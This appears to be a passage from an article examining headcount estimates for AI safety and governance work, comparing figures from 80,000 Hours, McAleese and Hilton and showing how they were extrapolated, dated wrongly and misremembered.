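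The figure of around 1,000 comes from the 80,000 Hours careers guide and covers only the problem of keeping AI systems under human control. For many other risks from AI, 80,000 Hours puts the number of people in the tens. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a total of a few thousand, because ten further risks with 50 people each would bring 1,000 up to only 1,500. To reach the higher total, 80,000 Hours must be including many people who work on AI policy in general, or on problems such as cyberattacks and bioweapons where AI is one threat among several.

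Neither figure can be split to give a total for governance. Non-technical work made up 45% of McAleese's 2025 count, but he calculated that share from organisations that identify with AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks he missed people who work elsewhere. Applying the share to, say, 3,000 people would give 1,350, but this assumes that the same share of the people he missed do non-technical work.

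When a reader asked how many people worked on each type of risk, Todd said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, possibly better estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) but had not published them. Based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field, he was fairly confident that thousands of people worked on misalignment, not tens of thousands, and he said many of the other main risks got less attention. His "thousands" is higher than the guide's "around 1,000" for nearly the same problem, so even estimates from people close to 80,000 Hours may differ by a factor of two or more.

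There seems to be no organisation-by-organisation count from 2026. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to McAleese's 2025 count in July 2026, when it was ten months old. If governance was still growing at 50% a year, the number of people working on it would have risen from his 489 to about 690 by then, or to about 610 at 30% a year.

### The 400 figure after 2022

Hilton and McAleese's total of 400 stayed in use long after the people behind it had changed jobs and new organisations had opened. In March 2024, Vaipan asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what had happened to the "only 400 people" figure for AI safety and governance, and whether anyone had updated it, given how many organisations had started since. Vaipan dated the figure to 2020, two years too early. Anyone who made the same mistake would have expected four years of growth since the estimate, when only about eighteen months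 had passed.

McAleese replied with an extrapolation. His 2022 model had the number of technical researchers growing by 28% a year, and he applied this rate to the whole field:

400 × 1.28^1.5 ≈ 580

He suspected the true number was much higher, because he thought AI safety research at universities had grown faster than the new organisations connected to effective altruism.

At 28% annual growth, 400 people would become about 840 in three years, roughly a quarter below the 1,100 McAleese counted in 2025. The shortfall is larger in governance, where the same rate turns 100 into 210 and he counted about 500. Some of that gap comes from the wider list. The rest would be expected, because the rate was fitted to technical researchers from 2000 to 2022 and was applied to policy work just as governments began hiring for it. McAleese later added the 2025 figures to the forum discussion as a second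 answer.

Others misremembered the number itself. The reader who questioned Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours "used to say 200 people" in about 2021. In August 2022, Hilton estimated 300 people in total, about 200 of them in technical research, so the reader may have been thinking of only the technical researchers.

80,000 Hours has also gone back to a figure it had replaced. Its article on power-seeking AI, first published in July 2025, cites its 2022 estimate that about 300 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI, then gives McAleese's newer total of more than 1,000. Growth to 1,100 appears to be 54% a year when measured from 300, but is 40% when measured from Hilton's revised total of 400.

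An outdated figure matters most to someone deciding whether to join the field. On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, governance scores 8.0 with 100 workers and 6.6 with 500. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours assumes, someone using the 2022 figure in 2025 would overestimate the value of one more governance worker by a factor of about five.
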